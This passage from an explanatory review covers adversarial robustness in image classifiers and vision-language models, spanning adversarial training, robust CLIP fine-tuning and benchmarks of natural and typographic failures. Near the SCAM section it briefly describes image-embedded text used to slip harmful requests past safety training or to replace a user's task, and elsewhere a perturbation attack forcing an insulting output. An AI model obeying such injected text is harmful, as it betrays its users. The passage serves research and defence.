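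Scale helps with these changes, which are the same for every model, but the benefit disappears from the scores when an attacker computes a new perturbation for each model. In the tests described earlier, small and large CLIP models both scored 0.0%. ViT-L/14 recognised most of ImageNet-A, but pixel changes too small for people to notice still defeated it.

### Does robustness arrive with capability?

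People who expect more capable models to be more robust argue that capability and robustness both depend on good internal representations, and that a truly intelligent system would not mistake a dog for a cat because of a faint pattern of pixels. Their opponents reply that average and worst-case performance are different things, just as a program's speed and security are. They add that intelligent people still fall for optical illusions, and that attackers can improve along with the systems they attack. Ren and colleagues list similar arguments on both sides and call them dubious, because equally plausible reasoning leads to opposite conclusions.

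For difficult natural photographs, the measurements support the first view. Accuracy has risen on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, and leakage of test pictures into training data probably doesn't explain most of the gain. The mistakes have also become less strange. Peychev and colleagues found that on ordinary ImageNet pictures, models trained on more data make fewer severe errors than equally accurate models trained on less.

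Fixed tests can still exaggerate progress, because developers use them to decide what works. Bolya and colleagues judged their changes to training by the average score on six test sets, including ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, so they were more likely to keep changes that happened to suit those pictures. This probably accounts for only a small part of the gain, because the changes are general and most of them raised nearly every score. However, scores on pictures that nobody had used to choose the changes would be a better guide to progress.

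New failures are also easy to collect, as ImageNet-Hard showed. But any imperfect model makes some errors, so a low score on a newly filtered set does not mean that failures are as common as before. The share of the pool that the filter keeps is a better sign, and it would presumably be smaller for a stronger model than for ResNet-50. If that share keeps shrinking, models are becoming more robust to natural photographs.

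For computed perturbations, the evidence favours the second view, at least for the ordinary models that researchers have attacked. Models that score 0.0% could still have improved slightly, just as Gilmer and colleagues found that the distance to the nearest error grew slowly for spheres. Measuring the smallest perturbation that fools each model, using models of different sizes with no robustness training, would show whether greater capability makes attacks any harder.

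## What training for robustness gains and costs

Scale alone has done little to stop gradient attacks, so developers who want a network to resist them mainly use adversarial training, which generates images altered to fool the network as it learns and trains it on them. The resulting networks keep much of their accuracy under attack. However, training them takes several times as much computation, and they usually do somewhat worse on ordinary pictures and often on difficult photographs as well.

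### One step of adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for weights θ with a low average loss. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the average loss low after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to every picture:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

The attacker picks the perturbation δ that maximizes the loss, and the developer picks the weights that minimize this maximum loss. Finding the exact maximum is impractical for a large network, so developers approximate it with a few steps of PGD.

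Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, follow a leading recipe for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. In outline, one training step goes like this:

1. Take a batch of 1,024 or 2,048 labelled pictures and add a random perturbation within the budget to each.
2. Run ten steps of PGD against the current network, moving each pixel value by 2/255 per step.
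3. Compute the loss on the perturbed pictures, using the original labels.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce that loss, then start again with a new batch.

If the network labels a picture "horse" with 90% confidence, the loss is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11, so ordinary training would barely change the weights. If PGD cuts the confidence to 20%, the loss rises to 1.61 and the weights change much more. The next attack targets the new weights, so the network cannot succeed by memorising old perturbations.

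Bartoldson and colleagues use a variant of this loss called TRADES. It adds the ordinary loss on the unaltered picture to a penalty for any difference between the network's outputs on the unaltered and altered pictures. Developers can give the penalty more weight to favour robustness, or less to favour ordinary accuracy.

The ten attack steps make each training step about nine times as expensive as an ordinary one.

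### Records on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 was 45.8% accurate against a 20-step PGD attack. In 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues raised the record under the stronger AutoAttack from 71.07% to 73.71%, with perturbations of up to 8/255. Their network scored 93.68% on unaltered pictures, while the best ordinary networks classify almost all of them correctly. Training used 500 million samples, seven-eighths of them made by image generators, and took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

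*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) cites AdvXL, a 2024 project. Its best ImageNet model kept 71% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, more than 10 points above earlier robust models, and scored 83.9% on unaltered pictures. It used about a billion parameters and 5 billion training examples. The ImageNet limit on pixel changes is half the CIFAR-10 limit, so the two records are not directly comparable.

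Researchers have worked on this problem since 2013, and progress has been slow. Zaremba and colleagues quote a 2024 talk by Nicholas Carlini, who helped break the defences that hid gradients: "we wrote over 9,000 papers in ten years and got nowhere". Given the records, this is an exaggeration, but changes of 8/255 still defeat the best of these CIFAR-10 networks on a quarter of the pictures, even though it has only ten classes to choose from.

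### How far scale could go

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether robust networks were simply too small or had too little data. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million generated pictures, and fitted a formula to the results. With perfectly realistic training pictures, it reduces to

$$\text{loss}=\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}+E$$

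where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants found by fitting. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both.

According to the formula, an earlier record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the amount of computation its developers had used. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more images with the same total computation, scored 71.59% under AutoAttack, about a point higher than the earlier model.

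It also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Approaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, which Bartoldson and colleagues equate to 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. This extrapolates the trend to about a billion times more computation, based on one family of networks and one training method, so it is better read as an argument for finding new methods than as a forecast. An experiment with people gives the predicted ceiling some independent support.

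Three members of the research team identified, on average, about 64% of the 2,629 perturbed pictures that the record network had misclassified. Assuming they would also have recognised the 7,371 that the network got right, their accuracy on the whole test would be 90.46%. GPT-4, given the same task, would have scored 85.31%.

The team classed 727 of the 2,629 perturbed pictures as invalid because they no longer matched their labels. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, as if the attack had changed the picture's subject. Earlier work by Guy Gaziv and others had also found that perturbations fool people more easily when the attacker computes them against a robust network. An attack on such a network has to alter features that people also use, and a perturbation limit of 8/255 is sometimes enough to alter them in CIFAR-10's tiny pictures.

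Leaving out the invalid pictures raises the network's score to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%, so the gap stays at about 17 points. The human figure is somewhat inflated, because a picture counted as valid only if at least one confident person, or two of the four raters including GPT-4, had recognised it. The comparison also favours people because the attacker computed the perturbations to fool the network, not people.

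### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

Many researchers have argued that a network must give up some ordinary accuracy to become robust. The earlier example of cats and dogs described by two numbers shows why this could happen. The first number separates the animals moderately well by a wide margin, and the second very well by a tiny one. If an attacker can move each number by up to 0.2, the results are:

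| Classifier | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Uses both numbers | 98.7% | 8.7% |
| Uses only the first | 84.1% | 83.1% |

A robust classifier has to ignore the second number, because the attacker can reverse it. Ignoring it lowers ordinary accuracy by nearly 15 points, and more training data would not help, since the first number contains no more information.

Photographs may be different, because people recognise nearly all of them and are hardly affected by small perturbations. The visible features must therefore contain enough information for high accuracy. On this view, robust networks lose accuracy because those features are harder to learn, and more data should help.

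The records partly support this second view. When Bartoldson and colleagues moved from their 79-million-parameter network to the record holder, which was larger and had more training, robust accuracy rose by 2.1 points and ordinary accuracy rose from 93.11% to 93.68%. AdvXL classifies 83.9% of unaltered ImageNet pictures correctly, well above the original ResNet-50's 76%. In both cases the network and the dataset grew together, so neither result isolates the effect of data. Some loss of ordinary accuracy also remains, since the CIFAR-10 record holder still gets 6% of unaltered pictures wrong.

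### Making CLIP robust

Training a model like CLIP from scratch on perturbed pictures would be very expensive. Most researchers instead fine-tune the finished image encoder, which means training it a little further, and leave the text encoder unchanged. The methods differ mainly in what they train the encoder to do with a perturbed picture.

TeCoA, the first of these methods, trains the encoder to match the perturbed picture to a sentence containing the correct class name, such as "a photo of a dog". FARE uses no labels. If φ₀ is the original encoder and φ the new one, it minimises

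$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi_0(x)\big\|_2^2\Big]$$

The new encoder learns to map a perturbed image to the vector that the original encoder gave the unaltered image. Because its vectors stay close to the original encoder's, developers can put it into a larger vision-language model without retraining the rest of that model.

Two recent methods use richer text than class names. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen, 2025) used another AI model to write a detailed caption for each ImageNet picture, then computed perturbations that moved the picture's vector away from both the caption's vector and the picture's original vector. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced AdvFLYP, which repeats CLIP's original training task on perturbed versions of a million captioned pictures from the web.

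The table shows CLIP models before and after fine-tuning. The results for the three larger models come from Abad Rocamora and colleagues, who used FARE. The ViT-B/32 result on ImageNet comes from Khodabandeh and colleagues, whose method, LORE, is a modified FARE. The last row gives AdvFLYP's average over 14 datasets.

| Model | Test | Budget | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
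| ViT-L/14 | ImageNet | 2/255 | 76.4% → 74.7% | 0.0% → 47.6% |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet | 2/255 | 77.2% → 76.8% | 0.0% → 48.4% |
| ViT-g/14 | ImageNet | 2/255 | 77.8% → 73.8% | 0.0% → 41.8% |
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 2/255 | 59.8% → 50.1% | 0.0% → 32.6% |
| ViT-B/32 | 14 datasets | 1/255 | 62.0% → 55.8% | 0.05% → 37.7% |

ViT-H/14 gained 48 points of robust accuracy and lost only 0.4 points on unaltered ImageNet pictures. ViT-g/14 did worse, possibly because Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained it with smaller batches. The small ViT-B/32 lost almost 10 points on ImageNet, but its training allowed pixel changes of up to 4/255, twice the limit for the larger models.

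Training with a larger perturbation budget lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures more. When Khodabandeh and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-B/32 with plain FARE, its accuracy on unaltered ImageNet pictures fell from 59.8% to 56.6% with a budget of 1/255, to 52.9% with 2/255 and to 42.6% with 4/255. Much of the loss occurred early in training, when the encoder's vectors for unaltered pictures moved far from the originals. LORE limits how far they can move. With a training budget of 4/255, it raised accuracy on unaltered pictures from 42.6% to 50.1% and robust accuracy at 2/255 from 24.1% to 32.6%. For a small DINOv2 encoder, LORE almost matched FARE's robust accuracy at 4/255 and scored 8 points higher on unaltered pictures. The training method therefore caused at least part of the accuracy loss in earlier work.

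Fine-tuning CLIP on class names can also make it too specialised. In tests by Waseda and colleagues, TeCoA scored 63.3% on unaltered images from ImageNet, its training set, but averaged 43.3% on 16 other datasets. FARE averaged 50.3% on those datasets, and the caption method averaged 51.6%. Captions that described an object's properties gave better protection than captions that only named it. Removing the nouns from the captions helped with recognising textures.

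These encoders are still fragile under larger perturbations. Xing and colleagues found that AdvFLYP's average robust accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 37.7% at 1/255 to 20.4% at 2/255 and 4.0% at 4/255. They also found that PGD greatly overstated the robustness of another fine-tuned CLIP, TGA-ZSR, which kept 37.9% accuracy under PGD at 1/255 but only 0.07% under AutoAttack. In tests by Waseda and colleagues, a version of TGA-ZSR kept 10.3% under AutoAttack at the larger budget of 4/255, so the size of the drop seems to depend on how the model was trained.

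### Robustness to photographs and video

Adversarial training prepares a network for one set of changes that the developer specifies in advance, and that set does not include unusual poses or cluttered backgrounds. It could still help with these if it made networks rely on the features that people use, but the early evidence was discouraging. Hendrycks and colleagues tested an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A, and it scored 1.68%, slightly below the standard version, though scores so close to zero are weak evidence.

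Taori and colleagues had a wider range of scores. Among models that had extra training data or some form of robustness training, they compared effective robustness under PGD attacks with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The correlation was −0.05, so one did not predict the other. Effective robustness to artificial corruptions such as noise, blur and fog had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2.

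Adversarial training did help with video in one sense. Taori and colleagues used two sets of clips in which neighbouring frames look nearly the same to a person. They measured accuracy on one frame from each clip, then on the worst frame within ten frames on either side. Adversarially trained models scored higher on the worst frames than expected from their single-frame accuracy, by an average of 6.7 points on one set and 4.9 on the other. This makes sense because neighbouring frames, like an image and its perturbed copy, differ by many small pixel changes.

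The benefit of adversarial training was mostly a smaller drop in accuracy from a lower starting point. On the worst frames, adversarially trained ResNet-50s were still, on average, 8.5 points less accurate than the ordinary version on the first set and 0.7 points less accurate on the second.

Training on perturbed pictures does not always harm performance on difficult images. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes, one adversarially trained network beat its ordinary counterpart by 5.7 points. In tests by Li and colleagues, EfficientNet-B7 scored higher on ImageNet-A when trained with AdvProp, which mixes perturbed pictures with ordinary ones. The way developers combine the two kinds of pictures probably matters.

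### Robust CLIP on natural adversarial images

For vision-language models, the most wide-ranging test so far is an audit of 22 models by Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*. It covered four ordinary CLIP models, six robust ones (four made with FARE and two with TeCoA), and four each from the SigLIP2, PaLiGemma2 and BLIP2 families. The researchers tested classification, outlining objects and answering questions about pictures. Besides ordinary data, they used three kinds of difficult image:

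- ImageNet-A.
- Pictures with misleading words on them. These included RTA-100, a set of 1,000 photographs of objects with a wrong name attached, for example on a sticker, and ImageNet pictures with a wrong class name added by computer.
- Generated pictures of ten kinds of animal. A program started with 20 descriptions per animal and bred them over eight generations, keeping those whose pictures most often caused errors. One example was "two green dogs wearing clothes stretching on a foggy day".

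The robust CLIP models scored 34.17% on ImageNet-A and 31.6% on RTA-100. Ordinary CLIP scored higher on both, although the two groups did about equally well on standard ImageNet pictures. Ordinary CLIP dropped to 38.25% on the generated animals. SigLIP2, which was not trained against perturbations, had the best results overall.

Maps of the image regions that influenced each model suggest one reason for the RTA-100 result. When the picture contained words, ordinary CLIP's answer depended heavily on the region with the text. Robust CLIP's maps were smoother, but the text still affected its answers. A sticker changes a few pixels by a large amount, so there is little reason to expect that training against small changes to every pixel would protect against it.

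The audit compares groups of models, which may differ in more than their robustness training. Xing and colleagues make a closer comparison between one CLIP ViT-B/32 before fine-tuning and the same model afterward. PMG-AFT is a version of TeCoA that also keeps the model's outputs close to those of the original CLIP. All the pictures here are unperturbed.

| Test set | Original CLIP | PMG-AFT | AdvFLYP |
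|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 59.8% | 61.7% | 52.4% |
| ImageNet-R (renditions) | 65.1% | 59.9% | 60.4% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 39.5% | 36.9% | 37.1% |
| ObjectNet | 33.3% | 21.5% | 22.4% |
| ImageNet-A | 29.7% | 12.3% | 13.3% |

Both methods cut accuracy on ImageNet-A by more than half and on ObjectNet by about a third. PMG-AFT's ImageNet score went up, so its losses cannot be a side effect of lower ordinary accuracy. Training on ImageNet's own pictures could have narrowed what PMG-AFT recognises even without perturbations, but this cannot explain the losses of AdvFLYP, which trained on web pictures and lost nearly as much. A firmer conclusion about whether the perturbations caused the losses would need a third model, fine-tuned on the same web pictures without perturbations.

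One possible cause is that objects in ImageNet-A are often small, so recognising them takes fine detail that training against perturbations teaches an encoder to ignore. Whatever the cause, replacing CLIP's encoder with a robust one may make a model harder to attack but less accurate for ordinary users.

### Extra reasoning as a defence

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers can let them write more. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether this extra reasoning makes models harder to attack, even without adversarial training for the tasks. For many text-based attacks, the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer.

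They also tested o1-v, a version of OpenAI's o1 model that accepts images, on ImageNet-A and Attack-Bard. The Attack-Bard pictures contain perturbations of up to 16/255 that other researchers had computed to defeat Google's Bard chatbot. These pictures also fooled GPT-4V 45% of the time. The prompt for o1-v listed the possible classes. More reasoning generally raised accuracy on ImageNet-A, Attack-Bard and the unperturbed originals of the Attack-Bard pictures.

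*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that the success rate of the Attack-Bard pictures against o1-v fell only from 46% to 39% at the highest level of reasoning shown. Some of this improvement may have come from better recognition in general, because accuracy also rose on the unperturbed pictures. The Attack-Bard pictures were a fixed set made for a different model, so an attacker with access to o1-v's weights would probably have succeeded more often.

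McDonald and colleagues argue that reasoning cannot help much if the image encoder has already passed on a distorted description of the picture. They predicted that extra computation would protect a model more if its encoder was already robust. They tested this on three versions of LLaVA, an open vision-language model. Under attack, the ordinary version correctly answered 0.0% of a standard set of questions about pictures. A version with a FARE encoder got 23.0%, and Delta2-LLaVA, which had much more adversarial training, got 61.0%.

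In one experiment, the attacker perturbed an image by up to 16/255 to make the model produce an insulting sentence that was also written in the image. After 300 steps of PGD, the researchers measured the attacker's loss, which is higher when the model is further from producing the sentence. They then repeated the attack with an instruction in the prompt to ignore any text in the image.

| Model | Attacker's loss without the instruction | With the instruction |
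|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 2.0 | Attack succeeded |
| LLaVA with FARE encoder | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| Delta2-LLaVA | 12.4 | 21.1 |

The instruction helped only the most robust model. Each figure is an average of two runs, and the result for ordinary LLaVA varied widely between them, but the difference for Delta2-LLaVA is far larger than its variation between runs. With smaller perturbations, extra computation also began to help the less robust models.

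Attacks on Delta2-LLaVA also had to change the image visibly. To make the model call a football a cube, PGD made the ball look boxy, whereas noise-like patterns were enough to fool ordinary LLaVA.

McDonald and colleagues applied FARE to the encoder of an open reasoning model, InternVL 3.5, and tested the model on Attack-Bard. The original model gained little from longer reasoning, while the version with the robust encoder gained significantly more. For a perturbed picture of a weevil, a beetle with a long snout, the snout came up 28 times in the robust version's reasoning and four times in the original's. The original concluded that the animal had no snout and gave the wrong answer.

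## New images selected against vision-language models

Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-A from images that ResNet-50 misclassified, and the best models now classify more than 90% of it correctly. Researchers have since collected images that stronger models get wrong. Most of these models answer questions in words, so an adversarial example is now often a photograph paired with a question. This makes a fair test harder to design, because a model can sometimes guess the answer from general knowledge without using the photograph.

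### Two pictures and two questions

In MME, a popular test of vision-language models, the answer to "Does this artwork exist in the form of a painting?" is "yes" 97.5% of the time. *NaturalBench* (2024) shows that a model can exploit such patterns without seeing the images. Its designers trained the language model GPT-3.5 on the text of half the questions from several popular tests. On the other half, it scored far above chance and sometimes matched a version of LLaVA trained on the same questions with the images.

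They therefore arranged photographs in pairs and gave each pair two questions, each with a different answer for each photograph. Here is an imaginary pair, in which a man hands a cup to a child in one photograph and the child hands it to the man in the other:

| Question | Photograph 1 | Photograph 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Is the man giving the cup? | Yes | No |
| Is the child giving the cup? | No | Yes |

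A model that ignores the photographs gives the same answer to a question for both, so it is right once and wrong once. The main score, group accuracy, counts a pair only if all four answers are right. Always answering "yes" scores 0%, and guessing each answer at random scores 1/16, or 6.25%.

To find suitable pairs, the designers used two models that score how well a picture *i* fits a caption *t*: CLIP and BLIP-2. If *S* is that score, a model matches two pictures with their captions correctly when

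$$\min\big(S(i_0,t_0),\,S(i_1,t_1)\big) > \max\big(S(i_0,t_1),\,S(i_1,t_0)\big)$$

They searched a collection of captioned photographs for pairs that failed this condition and found about 2,000. People removed about 800 of these because one caption fitted both photographs. ChatGPT then wrote questions from the captions, and they kept a question only if two annotators agreed on the answer. The first release had 10,000 combinations of a photograph and a question, including photographs from other collections and some questions in Chinese and Hindi.

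People scored above 90%, while GPT-4o, one of the strongest of the 55 models tested, scored more than 50 points lower. Group accuracy widens this gap, since a model that gets 80% of single answers right would get only about 41% of the groups right if its errors were independent (0.8⁴). Even so, many models often gave the same answer for both photographs, which suggests that they were relying on the wording of the question.

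The selection was milder than ImageNet-A's, because nobody used a model's correct answer as a reason to discard a question. But CLIP helped choose the photographs, so they may be unusually hard for models that use a version of CLIP as their image encoder, such as LLaVA.

### Written words that override objects

In 2021 researchers at OpenAI put a handwritten "iPod" note on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* describes how several dollar signs in a picture of a poodle led CLIP to label it a piggy bank. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, 2021) reported these typographic attacks, in which the model classifies a picture by the writing in it instead of the object.

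The weakness comes from CLIP's ability to read. Captions on the web often repeat words that appear in the picture, such as the title on a book cover, so reading helps CLIP match pictures with texts. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* reports that some of CLIP's neurons respond both to a thing and to symbols of it, and suggests that earlier systems did not have this weakness. A network trained only on ImageNet's labels gains little from learning to read.

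Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025), in *SCAM*, measured the effect with 1,162 photographs of everyday objects. Beside each object is a sticky note with an unrelated word written on it, such as "taxi" next to a clock. The model has to choose between the object and the word. For comparison, the researchers made a copy of every photograph with the writing covered up. These are some of the accuracies:

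| Model | Writing covered | Writing visible |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (336 pixels) | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| LLaVA-Llama 3, 8B | 98.1% | 39.5% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13B | 98.9% | 58.0% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

Guessing between the two options would get 50% right, so CLIP did worse than chance when the image contained the word. All four LLaVA models use the same CLIP encoder as the model in the first row. The 34B version still named the object 84.9% of the time, so the encoder's output must contain enough information for a better language model to identify the object. But larger language models did not always help. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the 12B model scored 52.0%, below the 4B model's 58.1%, while the 27B model scored 81.7%.

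Accuracy also depends on the training data. Westerhoff and colleagues tested one CLIP design, ViT-B/16, trained on ten different datasets, and its accuracy with the writing visible ranged from 68.4% to 91.8%. The version trained on an unfiltered web collection scored 88.7%, while the version trained only on images and captions from that collection that an existing CLIP model rated as well matched scored 71.2%. This is probably because CLIP gives high scores to pictures that contain the words of their own caption, so filtering with it keeps examples that teach a model to read text in images.

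Nobody used a model to select these photographs, and each has its own control, so the fall in accuracy directly measures the word's effect. The photographs cover only one simple kind of attack. *QuISE* (2026), which proposes a defence, reports that researchers have since used writing in images to give chatbots instructions. One method turns a harmful request into a picture of text to get it past safety training that focuses on typed requests, and another hides a new task in the picture to replace the one the user set. GPT-4o's score of 96.8% on sticky notes is little evidence of how it would respond to either method.

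### More fingers than expected

A model's expectations can override what a picture shows even when the picture contains no text. For *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney*, Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues (2025) collected 100 medical images of rare anatomy, such as a hand with six fingers, a pair of kidneys fused into one, or a heart that points to the right. They matched these with 100 images of typical anatomy and asked the same simple questions about both. The images include X-rays, ultrasound scans and ordinary photographs, and the team chose them for the anatomy they show, without regard to any model's mistakes.

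On average, the 25 models tested correctly answered 71% of the questions about typical anatomy and 28% of those about rare anatomy. Three medical students with little experience of radiology answered the same questions. The last column of the table gives the bias rate, which is how often the answer to a question about rare anatomy would have been right for typical anatomy.

| | Typical anatomy | Rare anatomy | Bias rate |
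|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 91.2% | 83.0% | 11.7% |
| GPT-5 | 79.9% | 43.9% | 49.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.1% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.0% | 40.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 81.1% | 26.0% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 87.0% | 18.0% | 76.0% |

GPT-5 got 56.1% of the rare images wrong, and in about seven-eighths of those cases it gave the textbook answer. When the kidneys were fused, models reported two separate kidneys 96% of the time. The scores on typical anatomy are hard to interpret, because a program that always gave the textbook answer without looking at the image would get every typical image right and every rare one wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite beat GPT-5 on typical anatomy and did much worse on rare anatomy, as would be expected if it guessed the textbook answer more often.

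Mayer and colleagues tried several remedies:

- **Larger models.** Between the 2-billion and 235-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, accuracy on rare anatomy went from 25.0% to 25.9%.
- **A warning.** Telling the models that the image might show a rare case raised accuracy by 4 to 14 points for seven of the eight models tested and lowered it by 6 points for the other.
- **More reasoning.** For three leading models, accuracy on rare anatomy varied by only 1 to 4 points between reasoning levels.
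- **Permission to be unsure.** Models offered "Unsure" as an answer chose it for only 2.5% of the rare images.

When the text of the question wrongly implied unusual anatomy, the models failed on the typical images instead. In a small follow-up with questions about treatment, three models did better on rare anatomy than on typical anatomy. But their written reasoning showed that they tended to pick the more cautious option, which happened to be right for the rare cases. Overall, they did about as well as a rule that ignored the image.

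With only 100 rare images, each model's score is uncertain by several points, but GPT-5's 36-point gap is far too large to be chance. The study tested models from 2025, and later ones may do better. It also used single images and simple questions, so it does not measure how patients with rare anatomy would fare if doctors used these models.

### Humanity's First Exam

By 2026 the leading models answered most easy visual questions correctly. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) looked for easy questions that models still sometimes got wrong. They wrote new ones about everyday skills such as counting, simple arithmetic and following instructions, some with images and some without. One shows several coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

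They tried each candidate question, or seed, four times on each of five models: OpenAI's GPT-5.5, two versions of Google's Gemini 3.1, and two Claude models from Anthropic. They kept a seed only if at least one of the twenty answers was wrong and the question was easy to explain, solvable without special knowledge, and surprising for a leading model to get wrong. In all, 321 seeds passed. The final exam has 544 questions in 136 families, each with four similar variants built from one seed.

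ImageNet-A's filter also gave models twenty chances at each picture, but there a single right answer was enough to remove it. The exam's rule is far looser. If the five models had a 5% chance of error on every attempt, a seed would produce at least one error with probability

$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 0.64$$

Even a question with a 1% chance of error would pass 18% of the time. These models therefore nearly always get many of the questions right, so a high average score was to be expected.

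What Kelly and colleagues wanted to measure was consistency. Suppose a model has probability *p* of answering a question correctly on each try, and the tries are independent. In *k* tries,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k$$

The score pass@*k* is the chance of being right at least once, and pass*ᵏ* is the chance of being right every time. With four tries, they come apart quickly:

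| Right on a single try | Right at least once in four | Right all four times |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100.0% | 96.1% |
| 97% | 100.0% | 88.5% |
| 90% | 99.99% | 65.6% |
| 60% | 97.4% | 13.0% |

The family version of the stricter score also requires success on every variant, so a model that counts the mugs correctly in one picture but miscounts them in a close variant gets no credit for the family. The five best of the 18 models tested were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, but their strict family scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%, with an average of 85.8%. The weakest model on this measure scored 18.6%, although it could solve nearly every family at least once.

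Visual questions accounted for 73% of all wrong answers. Longer reasoning helped much less with these than with questions about text and symbols. This may be because reasoning cannot recover a detail that the model never extracted from the picture, which is the explanation Mayer and colleagues give for their medical images.

### Unreliable or unable

A score based on one try per question cannot distinguish a model that makes occasional mistakes from one that lacks an ability. Two models could both score 97% on 100 questions, one because it has a 97% chance of answering each question correctly, and the other because it always fails the same three. Over four tries, the first model would answer practically every question correctly at least once but only 88.5% of them every time, while the second would score 97% on both measures.

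The top five models on Humanity's First Exam look more like the unreliable one, since none of them failed any family on every try. A user might remedy this by asking the same question several times and taking the most common answer, though this works only if the model gives the right answer more often than any other.

Other questions seem to be beyond current models. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes only questions that three people, working independently, all answered correctly. The researchers then removed the questions that models already answered well, leaving 2,876. They counted a question as solved if a model was right at least once in three tries. By this generous measure, the best of eight models, GPT-6-Astra, solved 65.6%, and no model solved more than 27.5% of the counting questions.

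A model with a 50% chance of answering correctly would fail three times in a row on one question in eight, so three failures do not prove that a model is unable to answer a question. Failures shared by many models are stronger evidence. In an earlier round of testing, all eight models failed 461 of the questions (16.0%) on every try, including 61.8% of the counting questions. One of these counting questions asked how many rings in a picture were exactly the same colour as a marked ring. The correct answer was 106, and four leading models gave answers ranging from 16 to 171.

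Expectation also causes some of these failures. Four models read the misspelt word "cirto" in a comic-style speech bubble as "Grito", Spanish for "shout", on all three tries. Repeating the question does not correct such mistakes.

The two tests reach different conclusions partly because their designers chose questions differently. Keeping any question that a model gets wrong even once in twenty attempts mostly selects questions on which models are unreliable. Removing the questions that models answer well leaves a larger share that they cannot answer at all. Neither result shows how common each kind of failure is in ordinary use. The people who checked the questions for Su and colleagues could also zoom in on the original images, while some of the models received resized versions.

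### Blurred, flipped and resampled pictures

Researchers can also damage ordinary test images in ways that could happen by accident. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) applied 49 kinds of alteration to the images in two existing tests, most of them at three strengths, for a total of 133 settings. They tested 11 open vision-language models but did not use any of them to choose or compute the alterations, so the results do not reflect selection against any particular model.

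On MMBench, a test of general visual understanding, nine models scored between 85.3% and 90.7% on the unaltered images. Most mild alterations cost a model no more than one point. The exceptions were often changes that a person would hardly consider the worst:

| Alteration | Average loss on MMBench |
|---|---|
| Strong darkening | 1.6 points |
| Mild solarising, which inverts the brightest values | 5.6 points |
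| Mild glass blur, which shuffles nearby pixels | 8.1 points |
| Inverted colours | 10.1 points |

Turning the image upside down lowered scores more than 39 of the 42 strongest alterations did. The largest losses came from resampling and elastic distortions. The worst setting lowered Molmo2-8B's score by 33.9 points, about 70% of the 48.4 points the model lost when the image was removed.

Larger models were not clearly safer within the range tested. The worst loss was 26.3 points for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL and 29.4 points for the 30-billion version. Saxena and colleagues point out that software routinely resamples images when preparing them for a model, so a careless setting could cause failures without any attacker.

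The second test, MMMU-Pro, shows why the choice of questions matters. It concentrates on university-level reasoning, and removing the images lowered the models' scores by only 7 to 17 points, so altering them could not do much harm. The alterations slightly raised the average score of the smallest Qwen3-VL, but this is probably noise from a sample of 532 questions.

### Questions that people selected

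Scale AI and the start-up Elorian released another test in October 2026, but did not use model failure to select its questions. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) asked people to write questions about what a picture or video implies, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones or why a man stops running after a bus. Reviewers rejected a question if a close-up of part of the picture would make the answer obvious, if answering it required expert knowledge, or if they disagreed about the answer. Of 3,466 questions, 522 passed all three rounds of review.

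Twenty people answered 93.1% of these questions correctly, and the best of 25 models, GPT-6-Astra, got 53.6% right. Without the images and videos, it scored 6.6%, so it could not have guessed many of the answers from the text alone.

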